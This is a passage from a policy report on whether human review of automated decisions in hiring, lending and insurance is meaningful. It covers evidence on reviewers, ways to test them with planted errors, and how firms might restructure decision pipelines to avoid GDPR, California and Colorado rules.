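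Skill also varies between reviewers. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm, possibly because they were better at identifying relevant information. Green's conclusion therefore seems right as a warning against assuming that any reviewer is good enough, but too strong as a claim that review can't work.

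### From the laboratory to the office

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial tasks and indirect measures. Wilson's participants earned $8.65 for about 25 minutes' work and never had to face a rejected candidate or a manager. They had no daily target, no 380 files to get through and no promotion to consider.

Those pressures can make review worse. The EDPS, which supervises data protection in EU institutions, gives two examples in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover welfare payments, many employees sent out debt notices without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume. In Poland, job-centre advisers could override software that sorted unemployed people into categories, but some local managers discouraged or banned overrides.

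The best recent evidence on real employees comes from *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 18,490 small-business loans that 24 officers at a Chinese lender approved in 2024. An AI model recommended whether to lend and on what terms, and an officer decided after an online meeting of about half an hour. The average loan earned 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan if the company had followed the AI. But for about 43% of the loans, the officer's decision was worth less than the AI's recommendation would have been.

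They added more when they recorded information that the AI lacked, such as whether a borrower's family would help. They added less at busy times and when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. In July 2024 the company began to judge staff on the quality of their loans as well as the number. Pressure to approve loans then did less damage, although fatigue did more. Chen and colleagues also suggest that staff may change recommendations mainly to show that the company still needs them, a motive that laboratory participants lack.

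The profit under the AI is an estimate, the data leave out rejected loan applicants, and a profitable decision isn't necessarily a fair one. Still, the study suggests that employees can improve on software when they have time and their own information. A lender can justify spending half an hour on a loan of about 160,000 yuan, but few employers would spend that long on each of 380 rejected job applicants.

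Better software may make attention harder to sustain because reviewers find mistakes less often. At ten minutes a file, a perfect reviewer finds a mistake about every 100 minutes if the software is wrong 10% of the time, but only about every 1,000 minutes, or two working days, if it is wrong 1% of the time. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models people as putting in less effort as the AI improves, so a person working with a very good AI can do worse than one working with a weaker AI. Experiments that contain many AI errors may therefore overstate how alert employees would be on the job.

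### Four measures of review

Since laboratory results can't establish how a particular employer's recruiters work, someone has to measure them on the job.

Time per case is the easiest measure, because the software usually records it. An average of 1.2 seconds, as in the insurance denials, nearly rules out real review. Moderately short times are much weaker evidence against it, since the assistant for default judgments made people faster and more accurate.

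The override rate is also easy to collect, but it mixes up the quality of the software with the quality of the reviewer. In this example, neither reviewer overturns any correct output:

| | Software right 99% of the time, perfect reviewer | Software right 90% of the time, reviewer who catches one error in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Software errors | 10 | 100 |
| Errors corrected | 10 | 10 |
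| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Errors left | 0 | 90 |

An override rate of 1% can result from software that is wrong 1% of the time and a reviewer who catches every error, or from software that is wrong 10% of the time and a reviewer who catches a tenth of the errors. Nobody can tell how many errors the reviewer catches without knowing how often the software is wrong. The EDPS cites an audit which found that Spanish police followed VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That rate is a good reason to investigate, but it isn't enough to tell whether the officers deferred too much.

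A third measure is agreement with an independent reviewer who has not seen the software's output. Suppose an outside recruiter reads 200 applications without seeing the software's scores and disagrees with the software about 30 of them. The employer's own recruiter agrees with the outsider on 170 files, or 85%. She could have reached 85% by approving everything the software recommended, so the 30 disputed files are the informative ones. She probably deferred to the software if she sided with it on all 30, but was probably forming her own view if she sided with the outsider on 18. Careful reviewers also disagree with each other, so a second outsider should read the same files to show how much disagreement is normal.

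The most direct way to test human review is to plant errors and see whether reviewers catch them. X-ray luggage screeners already use software that inserts fictional threats at unpredictable moments and shows them whether they noticed. An employer could similarly give reviewers invented job applications with wrong scores, then remove the applications before they affect any real candidate.

### A planted-error test with 50 errors

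Suppose a tester hides 50 known errors among a recruiter's files over several months. A careful reviewer catches 60% of such errors and a nominal one catches 5%. If each error is equally easy to spot and catching one doesn't affect the next, the binomial distribution gives these results:

| | Careful reviewer | Nominal reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected catches | 30 | 2.5 |
| Range covering at least 95% of tests | 23 to 37 | 0 to 5 |
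| Chance of landing on the wrong side of a pass mark of 13 | About 1 in 4 million | About 1 in 1.3 million |

The two reviewers are almost impossible to confuse. Even with only ten planted errors and a pass mark of three, the test would misclassify each of them about 1% of the time.

Separating a careful reviewer from a mediocre one is much harder. If a mediocre reviewer catches 40% of errors and the pass mark is 25 out of 50, she passes about 10% of the time, while the careful reviewer fails about 6% of the time. A regulator could use a short test to expose rubber-stamping but would need a longer one to rank reviewers who are all trying.

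The tester also has to include files that the software scored correctly. Otherwise a recruiter could catch every error by reversing every result. A recruiter who reversed 60% of files at random would catch about 30 of the 50 errors, the same as the careful reviewer, but would also overturn about 30 of every 50 correct results.

Testing reviewers with planted errors requires a known right answer, and Laux and Ruschemeier point out that for many decisions nobody can identify one. A tester can plant a misread date or another applicant's test result, but can't easily plant a mistake about who would make the better supervisor, so the method measures reviewers' attention better than their judgement.

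Changing the score avoids this difficulty. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts*, a field experiment in college admissions, tests only whether different scores lead to different decisions about the same person. An employer could show some recruiters an invented application with a score of 45 and others the same application with a score of 75. If most of the first group reject it and most of the second accept it, the score is deciding the outcome, whether or not the score is correct.

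### How firms could game the measures

| Measure | How a firm could game it | What makes that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Keep each file open for the required minimum | Compare times on easy and difficult files |
| Override rate | Set a quota and reverse cases at random | Check whether the reversals were right, and set no target |
| Agreement with an independent reviewer | Pick a friendly colleague or let her see the scores | Have an outsider draw the files and hide the output |
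| Planted errors | Use obvious errors or warn staff about the test | Have an outsider supply errors modelled on real ones and spread them over the year |

A minimum viewing time is particularly easy to satisfy without reading. If the rule is 30 seconds and a recruiter spends 31 seconds on nearly every application, she is probably just waiting for the time to pass, since real reading times vary with an application's length and difficulty.

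Override quotas can do more damage, since they affect real people. If the software is right 99% of the time and recruiters must reverse 5% of its results, they have to overturn at least four correct results in every hundred. Lu found that too much disagreement made loan decisions worse, which is another argument against quotas.

Several measures are harder to game together than one alone. Random reversals raise the override rate, but they also produce false alarms on files the software scored correctly. Leaving files open for longer raises the recorded review time but doesn't catch planted errors. The EDPS also suggests having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the output. This makes deference easier to detect because any change of mind is on record. However, a recruiter in a hurry could enter "reject" every time and wait for the score.

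A tester should also check what happens after a reviewer disagrees. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes arrangements in which a person can only continue or stop a process from those in which the person's answer shapes the result. It warns that the person's answers could have no effect on what the machine does. If the recruiter reverses a rejection and the system sends the file back through the same model, the model may reject the applicant again without anyone noticing. The tester can check for this by reversing the decisions in a few invented cases and following each case to its final outcome.

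These tests need not cost much compared with the review itself. At ten minutes a file, a recruiter would take about 17 hours to review 100 files, 50 with planted errors and 50 scored correctly. That would cost $500 at the $30 an hour assumed in the earlier cost model. Testing ten recruiters would cost $5,000, about 1% of what that firm would spend on genuine review in a year. Preparing realistic files would cost extra, and the firm would have to pay someone outside the recruiting team to do it.

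## How firms may restructure AI decision pipelines

A test with planted errors covers only the files that reach a reviewer, and the employer decides which files those are. An employer whose recruiters would fail the test can give them more time and training, or it can send them only the few hundred files they can handle and leave the rest to the software.

That is one of at least ten ways to rearrange a decision pipeline, the sequence of steps between a person's data and the outcome for that person. Firms already use some of them, though it is often unclear whether they meant to avoid a rule. Others are likely by analogy, because taxpayers or banks responded similarly to similar rules. The rest are speculative, with a plausible motive but little evidence so far.

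| Restructuring | Status | Counterpart in tax or banking | Rule it could escape | Rule that would still apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a nominal reviewer | Already observed | Substitution clauses that nobody used | GDPR Article 22, read literally | UK Article 22A; Colorado's influence test |
| Showing a human only the survivors | Already observed | Bowater's sale of its land in five shares | Article 22, if the final choice is "the decision" | Article 22 as read in SCHUFA; New York's rule on screening |
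| Buying the decisive score from a vendor | Already observed in credit; likely by analogy in hiring | Bank conduits | Duties to explain the score | SCHUFA; Colorado's duties for vendors and users |
| Renaming a score as support or a summary | "Decision support" already observed; summaries likely by analogy | Repo 105, a loan reported as a sale | Colorado's definition of ADMT | Colorado's limits on the summary exclusion |
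| Approving in batches | Already observed | Subsidiaries with the cheapest staff that would qualify | Laws that require a human decision | Laws that require individual review |
| Approving by default when time runs out | Speculative | Quarter-end window dressing, loosely | Article 22, read literally | UK Article 22A; California's three-part test |
| Approving a policy instead of cases | Likely by analogy | One-off approval of a bank's risk model | UK rules, if the software only applies a human's rule | Colorado's influence test, with some doubt |
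| Describing a system as preparatory | Likely by analogy | Banks' estimates of their own risk | The AI Act's high-risk duties | The AI Act's rule on profiling; Article 22 |
| Having software draft the reviewer's reasons | Speculative | Boilerplate tax strategies | Tests that rely on written records | California's requirement that the reviewer analyse the output |
| Removing the human | Reported in copyright takedowns; likely by analogy in hiring | Keeping staff out of a country to avoid tax there | Duties or liability that a person's involvement creates | Discrimination law; UK safeguards |

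### One hiring process under five rules

Suppose a retailer advertises 20 jobs for warehouse supervisors and receives 10,000 applications. Software ranks them, and a recruiter reviews the top 200 and picks 50 people to interview. She spends ten minutes on each of the 200 files, which takes 33 hours and costs $1,000 at $30 an hour. She would catch any errors planted in those files to test her review, but nobody opens the other 9,800.

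If the retailer ran this process in each of these places, and were big enough for California's rules to apply, the results would probably be:

| Rule | The 9,800 nobody saw | The 200 the recruiter read |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated, on the reasoning in SCHUFA | Human decisions, unless she just follows the ranking |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Solely automated, so the safeguards apply | Meaningful human involvement |
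| California | ADMT, because no person reviewed the output | Outside the rules if she passes the three-part test |
| Colorado | Material influence, because the ranking excluded them | Arguable for the 150 she rejects |
| New York City | The tool needs an audit, because the ranking alone screened them out | The same audit covers them |

The retailer's best argument about the 9,800 applicants is that it made only one decision, the choice of 50 people, and that the recruiter made it. This is hard to reconcile with British guidance. In the ICO's example of meaningful involvement in ranking, a recruiter reviews all the scores, profiles and responses before deciding who progresses, whereas the retailer's recruiter does so for only 2% of applicants.

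In Colorado, a ranking can influence a decision by "constraining" it, which fits the cutoff at 200. It is less clear whether the ranking influences the rejection of the 150 people whose applications the recruiter reads. If she rejects someone ranked 180th, the state's interim draft would presume that the ranking influenced her, and the retailer could respond with evidence of her own assessment. The presumption would not help a rejected applicant who was ranked third, because the outcome goes against the ranking.

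The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) also covered technology that substantially facilitates human decisions, which might well have included the ranking of the top 200. The final rules dropped that wording. The agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* records that it also deleted wording from the risk assessment rules on evaluating the need for human involvement. The retailer still cannot know in advance who will be among the 9,800, so it would have to notify all 10,000 to give notice before it uses the ranking.

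Some European duties apply regardless of where in the pipeline the retailer makes its decision. Article 35 of the GDPR requires an impact assessment for extensive profiling on which a firm bases significant decisions, even if those decisions are not based "solely" on automated processing. The ICO's *What else do we need to consider if Article 22 applies?* confirms that the duty remains when a person is involved. The retailer would have to consider the risks of its ranking, but the assessment would not give a rejected applicant the right to a human decision.

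### How a human step can hide earlier exclusions

Two years before SCHUFA, Binns and Veale's *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021) identified five complications in applying Article 22 to multi-stage profiling. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt set them out in a 2022 review for the law journal Jotwell. All five arise in the retailer's process.

A firm may add enough human input to its decision process as a whole and still decide some people's cases with none. The retailer could truthfully say "Our recruiters choose who we interview" even though no recruiter considered 9,800 of its applicants.

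It is also unclear which stage counts as the decision. The retailer ranks applicants, cuts the list at 200, picks 50 and later offers 20 jobs. A person made the decision if it is the job offer or the choice of the 50, but software made it if it is the cut at 200. Article 22 gives no method for choosing between these stages, and the retailer will naturally point to one that the recruiter handled.

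It is also unclear whether an effect must actually occur, or only be possible, to count as significant. An applicant ranked 9,000th might have lost out under any method, while the applicant ranked 201st may have missed an interview because of the cut. If only actual effects counted, the retailer would have to work out who would otherwise have succeeded before it knew whom to protect. For a similar problem, the ICO's draft guidance says an organisation should apply the safeguards to everyone unless it can confidently separate the people who will be significantly affected from those who will not.

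An automated step early in the process can rule out an outcome regardless of what a person decides later. If software ranks job applicants and sends a recruiter only the top 200 files, she has full authority to choose among those 200, but she cannot choose the applicant ranked 201st because she never receives that file.

Finally, courts that focus on the last step can overlook the steps before it. Hildebrandt thinks this may be the most significant of the five, because earlier automated decisions shape the choices available to the person who makes the final decision. She gives the example of an estimate of what someone is willing to pay, which people then use in decisions on insurance, housing or credit. Similarly, the retailer's ranking might draw on another company's estimate of each applicant's reliability, but the recruiter would see only the rank.

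Careful human review at the final step can make the earlier automated steps harder to notice. An inspector who looked at the recruiter's work would find that she rejects 150 of the 200 people the software put forward and can explain why. But software alone makes 98.5% of the 9,950 rejections before the interviews. Suppose the software misreads the dates on 100 CVs. If the errors had no effect on rank, about two of those CVs would reach the recruiter. If the errors lowered applicants' rank, she might see none and would have no reason to suspect a fault.

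Binns and Veale expected these complications to make it difficult for courts and regulators to interpret the law clearly, fairly and consistently. The SCHUFA ruling has since made it easier to treat an early score as the decision, but it did not settle how strongly the later steps must depend on that score, the point a firm with several decision stages would dispute.

Governments have already argued that an early stage of a pipeline does not make decisions. When campaigners challenged British software that sorted visa applications, officials replied that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them", according to Palmiotto's *When Is a Decision Automated?*. The Home Office promised in August 2020 to stop using it, before a court could hear the case. A Dutch court examined an early stage in its judgment on SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud. According to *Digital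 welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the judges thought a risk report had a significant effect on the person it concerned. They left open whether Article 22 applied, but considered this effect when assessing the legislation under the right to private life.

### Approving without reading

If the retailer leaves the 9,800 to the software, it pays nothing for recruiters' time. A nominal reviewer who spent five seconds on each would need less than 14 hours and cost about $410. Approving all 9,800 at once with a button would cost almost nothing.

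California's rules give firms a new reason to claim that a person was involved in their decisions. According to an article in National Law Review, organisations can avoid "burdensome compliance activities" if their decisions have sufficient human involvement. This is accurate, but each firm judges for itself whether its reviewer's involvement is sufficient.

Approval by default would need even less work. The system could put the 9,800 rejections in the recruiter's queue and send out any that she had not stopped within two working days. At ten minutes a file, she could read 96 in that time, and the other 9,704 would go out unread. The retailer could truthfully say that a person had the chance to stop every rejection. But letting a deadline pass would not satisfy the ICO's draft guidance, which requires somebody to assess each decision before it takes effect, or California's requirement that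 the reviewer analyse the output.

The retailer could also have its head of recruitment approve the policy "reject everyone below 200th place" and treat that approval as a human decision in every case. Bank regulators similarly approved a bank's risk model, which then set the capital requirement for each loan. The argument that a human decided each case is weak as long as the policy depends on a score.

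It becomes stronger if the retailer replaces the score with filters that a person sets. Suppose requiring a forklift licence cuts the pool to 6,000 applicants, two years' experience cuts it to 2,400, living within 30 kilometres to 900, and being free at weekends to 200. If the job genuinely requires these things, the retailer has changed how it treats people, and applicants can at least see whether they qualify. But its analysts might have searched for filters that pick almost the same 200 people as the old ranking, in which case the retailer would keep the score's effect without using a score.

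Colorado's SB 26-189 would probably cover these filters, because it exempts narrow procedural tasks only if they do not materially influence the decision. But it also exempts databases, and the retailer could run all four filters as a database search. Hildebrandt similarly warned that AI laws covering only systems that learn from data will miss software that applies fixed rules.

### Moving or renaming the score

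If the retailer bought its ranking from a vendor, each company could describe the other as the decision-maker, as SCHUFA and its customers did. The SCHUFA judgment makes this less useful in Europe. Colorado gives duties to both companies, but the vendor's duty to supply documentation covers only uses for which it marketed, configured or contracted the tool. A vendor that sold a tool for "skills analysis" and banned customers from using it in hiring might therefore owe them no documentation, even if it knew that many ignored the ban.

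The applicant could learn less as a result. The retailer must tell a rejected applicant on request which kinds of data the software used, but only to the extent that the vendor gave it the necessary information. Vendors in Britain have been in a similar position. The ICO noted that many providers had not designed or marketed their tools to make hiring decisions, and later found signs that employers were using them that way.

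Renaming the output is easier than moving it. In Colorado, calling the ranking a recommendation would not help, because SB 26-189 lists recommending alongside ranking and scoring, but calling it a summary might. The statute has two exclusions for summaries. One covers a *decision* where software summarises, organises or presents information, but only if the software produces no score, ranking or other inference that materially influences the outcome. The other covers a *tool* that someone uses solely to summarise, organise, draft or present information for human review of administrative processing, and it does not repeat the condition about inferences.

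The retailer could turn off the ranking and have software write one line about each applicant. One line might read "ten years running a warehouse, all requirements met" and another "some relevant experience, two gaps in employment". A recruiter who skimmed these lines would probably reject the second applicant, even if the gaps were parental leave. Lawyers could disagree about whether "some relevant experience" is a summary or an inference. If the software also listed the most promising summaries first, it would be ranking applicants again.

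Defining technology by what it does can defeat some relabelling. During California's rulemaking, someone worried that companies would call their algorithms "AI" to escape rules that no longer mentioned AI. The California Privacy Protection Agency disagreed because the rules cover any technology that uses personal information to replace human decision-making, whatever its name. But the definition also depends on whether a human is involved, so a firm has more to gain by redescribing a recruiter's role than by renaming its software.

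From December 2027, vendors will have reason to label their systems "preparatory" under the AI Act. A vendor could sell one product that turns CVs into a standard table and another that sorts the table by columns the retailer selects. The first would probably avoid the high-risk duties and the second looks like an ordinary office tool, although together they might produce much the same top 200. Either product could still be high-risk under the Act's rule on profiling, but the vendor makes the first assessment of whether it is.

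### People who only appear to decide

Regulators ask whether a person really took part in a decision. A rejected applicant usually knows only whether a person seemed to. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, treat these as separate questions, which gives four possibilities. The hiring examples are illustrations:

| | A person really influences the outcome | Software settles the outcome |
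|---|---|---|
| A person appears to be involved | **Manifest humanity:** the recruiter reads a file and phones the applicant | **Skeuomorphic humanity:** software rejects the applicant in an email signed by the recruiter |
| No person appears to be involved | **Faux automation:** the recruiter rejects the applicant, and the website reports an automated result | **Full automation:** the website openly reports an automated result |

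Designers use "skeuomorphic" for an ornament that imitates an older technology, such as the shutter click on a phone camera. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe a human equivalent, a motor vehicle office clerk who turns a visitor away for having the wrong kind of insurance card and has no power to make an exception. The visitor argues because a human face suggests that arguing might work. The researchers also note that designers sometimes slow a system down because users distrust instant results. The retailer could likewise hold its 9,800 rejections for three days and sign them with the recruiter's name.

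Unlike a nominal reviewer, the signature gives the retailer no legal defence, but it makes applicants less likely to use their right to human intervention. An applicant who thinks a recruiter read her application has little reason to ask for a human to intervene. It is unknown how many employers do this, so the forecast that it will happen in hiring rests on analogy and is likely at most. Requiring employers to tell applicants about the software, before or after the decision, would counter the practice directly.

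Brennan-Marquez and colleagues argue that automated systems that look human harm the public as well as individuals, because voters cannot judge whether they are content to automate a field like hiring. The researchers accept a human face in some cases, since many people would want a doctor to deliver a grave prognosis even if a machine had made it. They also expect disputes over how to put real people back into the process, because doing so costs money and someone must choose where those people belong. For the retailer, where it places recruiters matters more than how many it has. A person who samples files before the cut at 200 could recover applicants whom an excellent reviewer after the cut would never see.

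Faux automation, in which a firm presents human work as automated, misdirects complaints instead of discouraging them. Google said in 2019 that people placed about a quarter of the calls made through Duplex, its automated phone assistant, and stepped in on about 15% of the rest. If a recruiter rejected an applicant out of prejudice and the website attributed the decision to software, the applicant would ask for an explanation of the software and learn nothing about the recruiter.

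Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls decisions with a powerless human "quasi-automation" and proposes seven criteria for judging whether a person is meaningfully involved. AI agents could make any such criteria harder to apply if inspectors rely on paperwork. An agent could open each file, pick out two facts from the CV and write a paragraph explaining the rejection in the recruiter's style, leaving the retailer with 9,800 individual reasons that the recruiter did not write.

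This is speculative, but firms have a clear incentive, because records of human review help them under both the ICO's draft guidance and Colorado's interim draft. One of Colorado's two summary exclusions covers tools used solely to draft information for human review. Such a tool does no harm if it helps a recruiter write up her own conclusions. An inspector could check whether the conclusions are her own by finding out whether the reasons were written before she opened the file, or by planting a fact in the CV that the software misreads. If her reasons repeat the software's mistake, she probably did not read the CV.

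### Taking the human out

Some firms will want fewer people in the process because a person's involvement can create duties or evidence. Companies sometimes keep employees out of a country for a similar reason, since staff who conclude contracts there can make the company liable for local tax. The retailer's recruiter writes notes that a rejected applicant might obtain in a lawsuit, and she may notice an applicant's age or accent. If the retailer let the software invite the top 50 directly, there would be no notes and no recruiter to question.

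The retailer would gain less than it might hope, because discrimination law still applies to its results and all 10,000 applicants would have the rights that go with automated decisions. In Britain these rights are fairly cheap to provide. Suppose 5% of the 9,800 applicants rejected before the recruiter's stage asked for human review. Reviewing those 490 files at ten minutes each would take about 82 hours and cost $2,450, compared with about $50,000 to read all 10,000 applications at the start. The ICO accepts either approach and says employers must choose between them.

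### What might hold firms back

Judging by the same figures, looser rules could do more than penalties to discourage nominal review. A British employer that stops clicking through 9,800 rejections saves about $410 and takes on perhaps $2,450 of appeals, plus the cost of notices. Few employers are likely to build a false record to avoid a net cost of about $2,000. In the EU, the retailer might not qualify for any exception that allows it to automate, which would give it more reason to pretend that a person decided. If so, nominal reviewers should disappear faster in Britain than in the EU, at least until the EU amends Article 22.

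Labour cost discourages firms from genuine review but does little to deter the other restructurings, because nearly all of them save recruiters' time. It may even lead firms to stop having recruiters click through every file and instead show them only the applicants who pass the AI screen. A firm that sends its recruiters 200 files does not have to pay anyone to click through the rest.

Discrimination liability is a stronger restraint, because a human signature does not remove it. Suppose half the 10,000 applicants are women, and the software's top 200 contains 130 men and 70 women. The software has passed 2.6% of the men and 1.4% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.54, well below the 0.8 warning level. The recruiter might then interview 25 of each, but that would not help the women the software had already rejected. Colorado also limits how much liability a firm can shift to a vendor. According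 to Davis Wright Tremaine, courts there will divide liability for discrimination by relative fault, and a contract cannot make one side cover the other's own violations. But a vendor is generally not liable when customers use its tool outside the documented purpose, which gives vendors another reason to define that purpose narrowly.

Reputation could matter, since 91% of British adults are worried about computers making important decisions without human input, according to a survey in the ICO's draft impact assessment. But this worry also gives firms a reason to display a human recruiter rather than admit to automation, so it discourages nominal review only if someone exposes it. Exposure also creates a legal problem for a firm that has promised customers a human decision. In a case against UnitedHealth, for example, a judge let contract claims over its insurance documents proceed.

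### Observations that would prove the forecasts wrong

| Forecast | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Firms add nominal reviewers | Testers plant errors at a random sample of Californian firms that claim human involvement, and most reviewers catch most of them |
| Humans see only the survivors | Logs from a random sample of employers show people opening low-ranked files about as often as high-ranked ones |
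| Vendors take over the score but disclaim the decision | By 2029 most vendors of ranking tools accept in their contracts that customers will reject people on the ranking |
| Scores become summaries | Employers in Colorado go on buying scores and rankings at the same rate as employers in other states |
| Firms approve in batches | Logs show reviewers approving rejections one at a time, with the file open |
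| Rejections go out by default | When queues grow too long to review, the rejections wait |
| A policy stands in for each case | In disputes, British employers concede that a cut-off score makes automated decisions |
| Ranking tools become "preparatory" | After December 2027 nearly all their providers classify them as high-risk |
| Software writes the reviewer's reasons | Reviewers' notes regularly contain relevant facts that the software missed |
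| Firms remove humans from hiring | The share of British employers that openly automate rejections stays flat to 2029 |

Most of these observations require access to firms' records, so a forecast could go unrefuted for years only because nobody could check it. The figures on Colorado and on open automation in Britain would be easier to collect, and a survey started now could establish a baseline.

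Firms may also not restructure because they don't expect anyone to enforce the rule. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), a guide to the GDPR, described Article 22's predecessor as a "dead letter" and suggested that Article 22 might plausibly see little use either. The fines and judgments since 2023 make that less likely in Europe. But if inspectors found many employers using software to reject applicants with no reviewer, notice or appeal, those employers would be ignoring the law, and the forecasts would have overestimated how much effort firms put into avoiding it.

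## Function-based rule designs compared

Better drafting does little about firms that ignore a law. For firms that respond to it, designs can be compared by how much a firm would have to change in substance to escape the rule. A rule that a firm can escape by having an employee click to approve a decision is form-based, whatever its wording. If the firm would instead have to stop using scores to reject people, it can hardly escape without treating people differently.

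| Design | What a firm must change to escape | Evidence that it resists gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Influence test | How much the score affects outcomes, or appears to | Untested for automated decisions |
| Reviewer criteria | Reviewers' authority, training and attention | Weak; firms meet similar tax rules cheaply |
| Graded duties | How closely people consider each case | Untested |
| Duties that apply whoever decides | The refusal itself | Strongest, from decades of credit notices |
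| Anti-avoidance clause | The purpose or effect of the arrangement | Fairly good in tax; untested here |
| Burden of proof on the firm | The evidence it can produce | Some, from tax and one case on Uber drivers |
| Records and planted-error tests | How reviewers actually perform | Untested as a legal duty |

### Tests of influence

Colorado's SB 26-189 applies when software's output is more than a minor factor in a decision and affects the outcome. Adding a human reviewer takes a firm outside the act only if it reduces the output's effect on the decision. The nearest precedent is the accounting rule based on expected losses, which banks escaped by selling a small share of the risk. Whether employers can escape the act with a similarly small change depends on what counts as a minor, or "de minimis", factor.

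The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two definitions of a de minimis factor in August. Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its impact is trifling, trivial or incidental, and it is not enough that other factors counted for more. Under Standard 2, a factor may be de minimis if independent factors played a significantly larger role.

Suppose an employer awards up to 70 points for an interview and 30 for a software score, and considers only applicants with at least 65. One applicant gets 50 for her interview and 10 from the software, which leaves her five points short. With a software score of 20, she would have had 70. She therefore lost the chance of the job because of the software, and under Standard 1 the employer would owe her an explanation. Under Standard 2, the employer could argue that the interview played a significantly larger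 role because it carried more than twice the weight. New York's rule has much the same loophole for employers who adjust their weights.

Both standards presume influence when the outcome matches the output, even if the decision-maker saw only the files the software let through. A firm can rebut the presumption under Standard 1 with evidence that the decision-maker recorded an independent judgement before seeing the output, and under Standard 2 with evidence that someone with authority and understanding independently reviewed other substantial information. The first kind of evidence seems harder to stage, because a person who reads a file after seeing the score may still defer to the score. The October interim draft adopted Standard 2, according to Crenshaw, who welcomed the choice on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

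### How Colorado replaced its 2024 act

Colorado's first AI act, passed in 2024, regulated "high-risk" AI systems. It covered a system if its output helped with a decision and could change the result, whether or not it did. Firms had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and those using the systems also had to run risk-management programmes and do yearly impact assessments.

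Governor Jared Polis had doubts when he signed it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, he described a "complex compliance regime", asked for amendments and formed a working group. In March 2026, the group proposed a new framework built around automated decision-making technology in its draft bill, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (Colorado AI Policy Working Group, 2026).

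The state was also under outside pressure. A presidential order of December 2025 had called the act "excessive State regulation", and the US Justice Department backed a developer's lawsuit against it in 2026 (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026, *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*). The developer, xAI, argued that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, according to CFO Dive. The legislature passed the replacement by an overwhelming majority in May.

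The new act drops the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments, and relies instead on notices, explanations, corrections and human review. But it covers more kinds of technology, because a system no longer has to infer anything to be covered. Marmor and colleagues note that software that only checks whether an answer falls within an acceptable range would qualify. A firm therefore gains less by replacing a learning system with fixed rules. It also gains less from avoiding the act in general, because the duties are lighter.

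Polis called the act "a model for the rest of the country", but consumer groups were less satisfied. In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Consumer Federation of America* (2026), EPIC, Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay supported the definition of material influence but asked the state to clarify that a human "rubber stamp" does not exempt a decision. They also wanted the rules to cover a general chatbot if someone uses it to produce a score. In October an EPIC lawyer testified that many of the draft rules would still let firms avoid responsibility.

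### How California dropped "substantially facilitate"

California began with an influence test but later dropped it. The March 2024 draft, preserved in an unofficial copy as AGORA's *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2024), covered technology that executed a decision, replaced human decision-making or "substantially facilitated" it. Substantial facilitation meant using the output as a key factor, for example when a reviewer treated a score as a primary factor. A recruiter who read every file but relied mainly on the score would still have been using regulated technology.

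The final rules dropped that phrase, so they no longer apply if a qualified reviewer takes part. The California Privacy Protection Agency explained in *FSOR Appendix B*, its answers to public comments, that it was focusing on a higher-risk use, giving businesses clarity and simplifying implementation.

Critics replied that even "glancing" human involvement would now exempt a firm, and that businesses had already used this strategy to avoid New York's hiring law. Some asked the agency to require that reviewers have sufficient authority, resources and time. The agency refused to change the text, but said that a reviewer who must analyse an output must also give it the necessary time and resources. That answer should help an inspector who finds five-second reviews. The agency also said that businesses could not "self-certify" their way out of the rule, because doing so wrongly would break the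 law. This is true, but it doesn't explain how the agency would detect violations.

The agency also rejected requests from businesses to limit the rules to fully automated systems and to exempt software that searches applications for keywords. It refused to drop the condition that exempt tools such as spreadsheets must not replace human decision-making, since firms could otherwise use them to circumvent the rules.

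The agency's board approved the package 5–0 in July 2025. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, reported that the final changes had cut the projected cost to businesses from $10 billion to $4.8 billion over ten years. The projected benefits were $282 billion, mostly because cybersecurity audits and risk assessments would reduce crime. Those figures cover the whole package, so they cannot isolate the savings from the narrower definition or the value of a real human review. TechNet, an industry group, still found the rules too broad, while a lobbyist for California's labour federation objected that the tools could replace human decisions with little or no oversight.

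### Criteria for the reviewer

A firm avoids California's rules if its reviewer passes the three-part test. Meeting all three conditions in substance would fulfill the law's purpose. But documenting a reviewer's training and authority costs far less than ensuring that the reviewer examines decisions attentively, and multinationals chose the cheaper measures when tax law required their subsidiaries to have substance.

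Colorado uses reviewer criteria differently. They govern the review that a person can request after a refusal, so meeting them doesn't take the firm outside the law. The Colorado Department of Law added detail in its August draft:

- Where feasible, the reviewer must not have made the original decision or work under the person who did.
- Managers must not steer the reviewer, and the firm must protect the reviewer from retaliation.
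- Automated decision-making technology may not assist with the review.
- The firm must give reasons specific to the evidence, and not just describe the software's general logic.

The first two address pressures that can make an office reviewer defer even when she has formal authority. But the August draft still has weaknesses. It treats a full reversal as a sign that the review was meaningful, so a firm could reverse a few cases just to make its reviews look meaningful. In one example, a shop refuses a customer its credit card, and the reviewer only has to confirm that the software worked and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, not examine the underlying evidence. That may be enough when the only question is whether the software applied the threshold correctly, but firms could cite the example when a customer disputes the score itself.

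Crenshaw considers the interim version still more prescriptive than the act. Both states' criteria take effect in January 2027, so there is no record yet of how firms respond to them.

### Graded duties

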